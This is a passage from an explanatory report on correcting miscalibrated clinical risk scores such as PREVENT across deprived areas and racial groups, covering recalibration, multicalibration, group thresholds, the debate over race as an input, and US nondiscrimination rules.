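Statin use may explain some of the disagreement. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 people in Southern California who were not taking statins at the start. Among those with a PREVENT score between 7.5% and 10%, predicted risk averaged 8.6%, close to the 8.1% who had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. But the rate was 13.5% among people who never took a statin and 6.1% among those who started one. A doctor deciding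 whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the risk without treatment, which PREVENT seems to underestimate.

The 13.5% is probably too high. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to start a statin and usually counts as untreated, while someone who started in the fifth year must have avoided a heart attack until then. The true untreated risk is likely between 8.1% and 13.5%.

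A model trained on people many of whom later received treatment will tend to underpredict risk for groups that receive less treatment, which matters when comparing neighbourhoods or races. Wright and colleagues note that among patients who qualify for statins, Black patients are less likely than White patients to take them.

The Baltimore study, *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, followed 1,998 adults, 56% of them Black. PREVENT ranked people by risk of cardiovascular death better than the older PCE equations, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.71. The researchers had no ZIP codes, so they tested each person's social circumstances instead. At the same PREVENT score, unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of people with jobs (interval 1.8 to 6.4). Poverty, education and home ownership had no such clear link.

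Adding unemployment to the score improved the ranking only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. The study included 55 cardiovascular deaths, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain. About half of the unemployed people were out of work because of disability or poor health, so unemployment may partly reflect illness that the score doesn't capture.

All of these tests grouped people by race, statin use or personal circumstances, so they do not show whether the ZIP index corrects the underprediction that the Cleveland audit found in deprived areas. Correcting that underprediction is the main reason to include the index.

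### Recalibrating one group at a time

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still correct its scores. If the scores are too low for one group, the simplest method adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of everyone in that group:

correction ≈ logit(observed rate) − logit(average predicted risk)

In the clinic's deprived tracts, the model predicted 216 events among 2,000 patients (10.8%), but 270 occurred (13.5%). The correction adds logit(13.5%) − logit(10.8%), or about 0.25, to the log-odds of each score in these tracts, which raises a score of 8% to just over 10%. Kamiran-Calders weights would shift the log-odds there by −0.26, almost the same amount in the wrong direction.

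The formula is approximate because it treats every patient as having the average score. When scores vary, the exact correction is larger. For example, if half of the patients scored 2% and the other half 19.6%, the average would still be 10.8%, but reaching 270 expected events would require a correction of +0.28. Software finds the exact value by trying different corrections until the predicted total matches the observed one.

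Recalibration keeps the order of patients within the deprived tracts, so the AUC there stays the same, but it moves those patients up the clinic-wide list. At a fixed threshold, the clinic would flag more people in the deprived tracts, catching some of the 108 events it now misses and raising more false alarms. Patients elsewhere keep the same scores, but they could lose places if places are limited.

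The method suits a model that leaves out a cause of illness shared by the whole group. It can't help the model distinguish between patients within the group. If the records miss many of the group's events, the method may even lower scores that should rise.

With 270 events, chance alone puts the correction anywhere between about 0.13 and 0.38. If the clinic were a tenth of the size, with 27 events, the interval would run from −0.15 to 0.66, and the hospital could do harm by applying the estimate in full. One compromise is to apply only part of it:

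share to apply = V ÷ (V + squared standard error)

V is the variance of the true corrections across groups. If those corrections typically lie within about 0.2 of zero, V is 0.04. The large clinic would then apply 90% of its estimate, or +0.23, and the small one 48%, or +0.12.

### When a hospital has too few patients

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines this problem at three Tennessee hospitals that use the same readmission model. The study corrected both the average and the spread of the scores, which takes more data than correcting the average alone. The table compares the number of records each hospital had with the number that statistical guidelines call for.

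| Hospital | Records needed | Records available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| First rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

A correction based on the urban centre's patients worked less well at the rural hospitals. Pooling the records of all three sites barely changed the correction, because the urban centre supplied 88% to 97% of the pooled data each year. A single correction for the whole clinic in the invented example would have the same problem, because most of the clinic's patients live outside the deprived tracts.

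Using only each rural hospital's own records brought calibration closer to the ideal on average, but the results varied more. The researchers report that oversampling these records up to the recommended number worked at the first rural hospital but failed at the second, where they suspect the correction followed chance patterns in a few patients.

The success at the first hospital is hard to explain, because copying every patient about five times adds no information and should barely change the estimated correction. The comparison covered only three pairs of years, so the success may be luck. The software may also have penalised large corrections, and such a penalty has less influence when there are more records.

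Brown and colleagues used intensive-care records from 208 US sites to simulate networks of large and small hospitals. They trained programs to generate artificial patient records resembling the real ones, then added the artificial records to the small hospitals' data. Among these programs, neural networks produced the most useful records and improved calibration the most.

In one version of the simulation, each small hospital trained its own generator. In another, the main hospital trained a shared one on data from all the small hospitals. A generator trained on one hospital's patients can only smooth out patterns already in its records. The shared version can use real information from other places, but this helps only if those places are alike. An auditor could train a shared generator on data from deprived tracts in several cities, but should test the result on real patients from each city.

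### Correcting many groups at once

Correcting the average error for deprived tracts can still leave errors for smaller groups, such as older women who live there. Multicalibration compares predicted and observed risk in many overlapping groups, often separately for low and high scores, and adjusts the predictions for a group with a large error. That adjustment can create errors in other groups, so the program checks them all again and repeats the process until every error is below a chosen limit.

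In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adjusted a heart-risk model and a fracture-risk model to improve their calibration within subgroups, using the records of more than a million Israelis for each model. They formed the groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Before the adjustment, both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. After the adjustment, the variance in calibration between groups was more than 90% lower for both models.

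Few health systems have a million patients to learn from. With fewer, the program would start to correct errors that are due only to chance, so the developer has to set a minimum group size and check the result on new patients. The hospital also needs to know which groups a patient belongs to whenever it calculates a score. An estimate of race from BISG is a poor basis for changing someone's score, even if it is good enough for an audit.

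### Separate thresholds

A hospital can also leave the scores alone and set different treatment thresholds for different groups. When the scores are too low for one group, this can have the same effect as recalibration. In the clinic's deprived tracts, a score of 7.9% corresponds to a corrected risk of 10%, so lowering the threshold there to 7.9% selects the same patients as correcting the scores and keeping a threshold of 10%.

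Recalibration is still the better choice, because doctors and patients also read the score itself. A patient told their risk is 8% when it is 10% may turn down a drug they would otherwise have taken. A corrected score also remains usable if the clinic later changes its threshold or uses the model for another decision.

If the scores are already right, setting separate thresholds for different groups means treating their members at different levels of risk, as in the lung cancer example. This is easier to defend for a phone call after discharge, which does little harm, than for a drug or an operation.

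### Should race or neighbourhood be an input?

The argument for using race is that leaving it out can make predictions worse for the people the omission is meant to protect, as it did for Black participants in the bowel cancer study. Wright and colleagues worry that PREVENT, which omits race, may also predict heart disease less accurately for Black patients and so reduce prevention among them. They ask whether including race or ethnicity might make the equations more accurate.

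Opponents of using race in clinical tools cite the formula that laboratories used for years to estimate kidney function, which gave a healthier result if the patient was Black. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed Black patients' access to transplants. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

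Many opponents of using race in these models would object even if it improved accuracy. Race is a social category, and a formula that includes it can make differences in living conditions or medical care look biological. Doctors may then accept a higher risk as natural instead of looking for its cause. In the bowel cancer study, for instance, taking better family histories might remove part of the reason for using race.

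Removing race from a model can also have large effects. Medicare rates dialysis centres partly by comparing the number of their patients who die with the number expected to. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping race and ethnicity from this calculation could make thousands of centres look better or worse even if their care stayed the same. The ratings may influence where patients go for treatment.

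These cases don't support a single rule for including race. A developer can compare a model with and without race on calibration in each group and on who would get treatment. Often the choice will matter little, as in the diabetes example. Where it matters more, measuring the factors that race stands in for is better than using either version, if the hospital can do it.

Using a neighbourhood deprivation index avoids some of these objections, because it doesn't assign anyone to a race. The index may also reflect things that affect everyone nearby, such as pollution or a distant clinic.

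Adding neighbourhood to the model as a predictor makes people's risk scores depend partly on where they live. Someone who moves across town gets a new score the same day, even though their health hasn't changed. A poor patient in a better-off area can get a lower score than they did before neighbourhood was added, and more than half of the invented clinic's poor patients live in such areas. Using ZIP codes makes this problem worse because they mix more kinds of people than census tracts do.

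The argument for including neighbourhood as a predictor is strongest when an audit has found that the model underpredicts risk in deprived areas, the outcome is well recorded, and people with higher scores get help. The argument is weak when the model predicts cost instead of need.

### What US law asks of hospitals

The main federal rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive money from the US health department (HHS). *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support care decisions (45 CFR 92.210). Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The list leaves out income and neighbourhood,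 but PREVENT is still covered because it uses age and sex. The rule requires no particular test, but *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025) suggests steps such as asking vendors about inputs and auditing tools in use. Section 92.210 was still in force in mid-July 2026, and the court ruling announced in June voided only the wider rule's gender-identity provisions (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026). Later in July, HHS ended liability under another law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, for policies that unintentionally harm a racial group, although it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is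 unclear whether an unintended racial gap in a model's errors would still break the rule. HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give race special consideration to reach underserved groups, which makes separate thresholds by race legally riskier.
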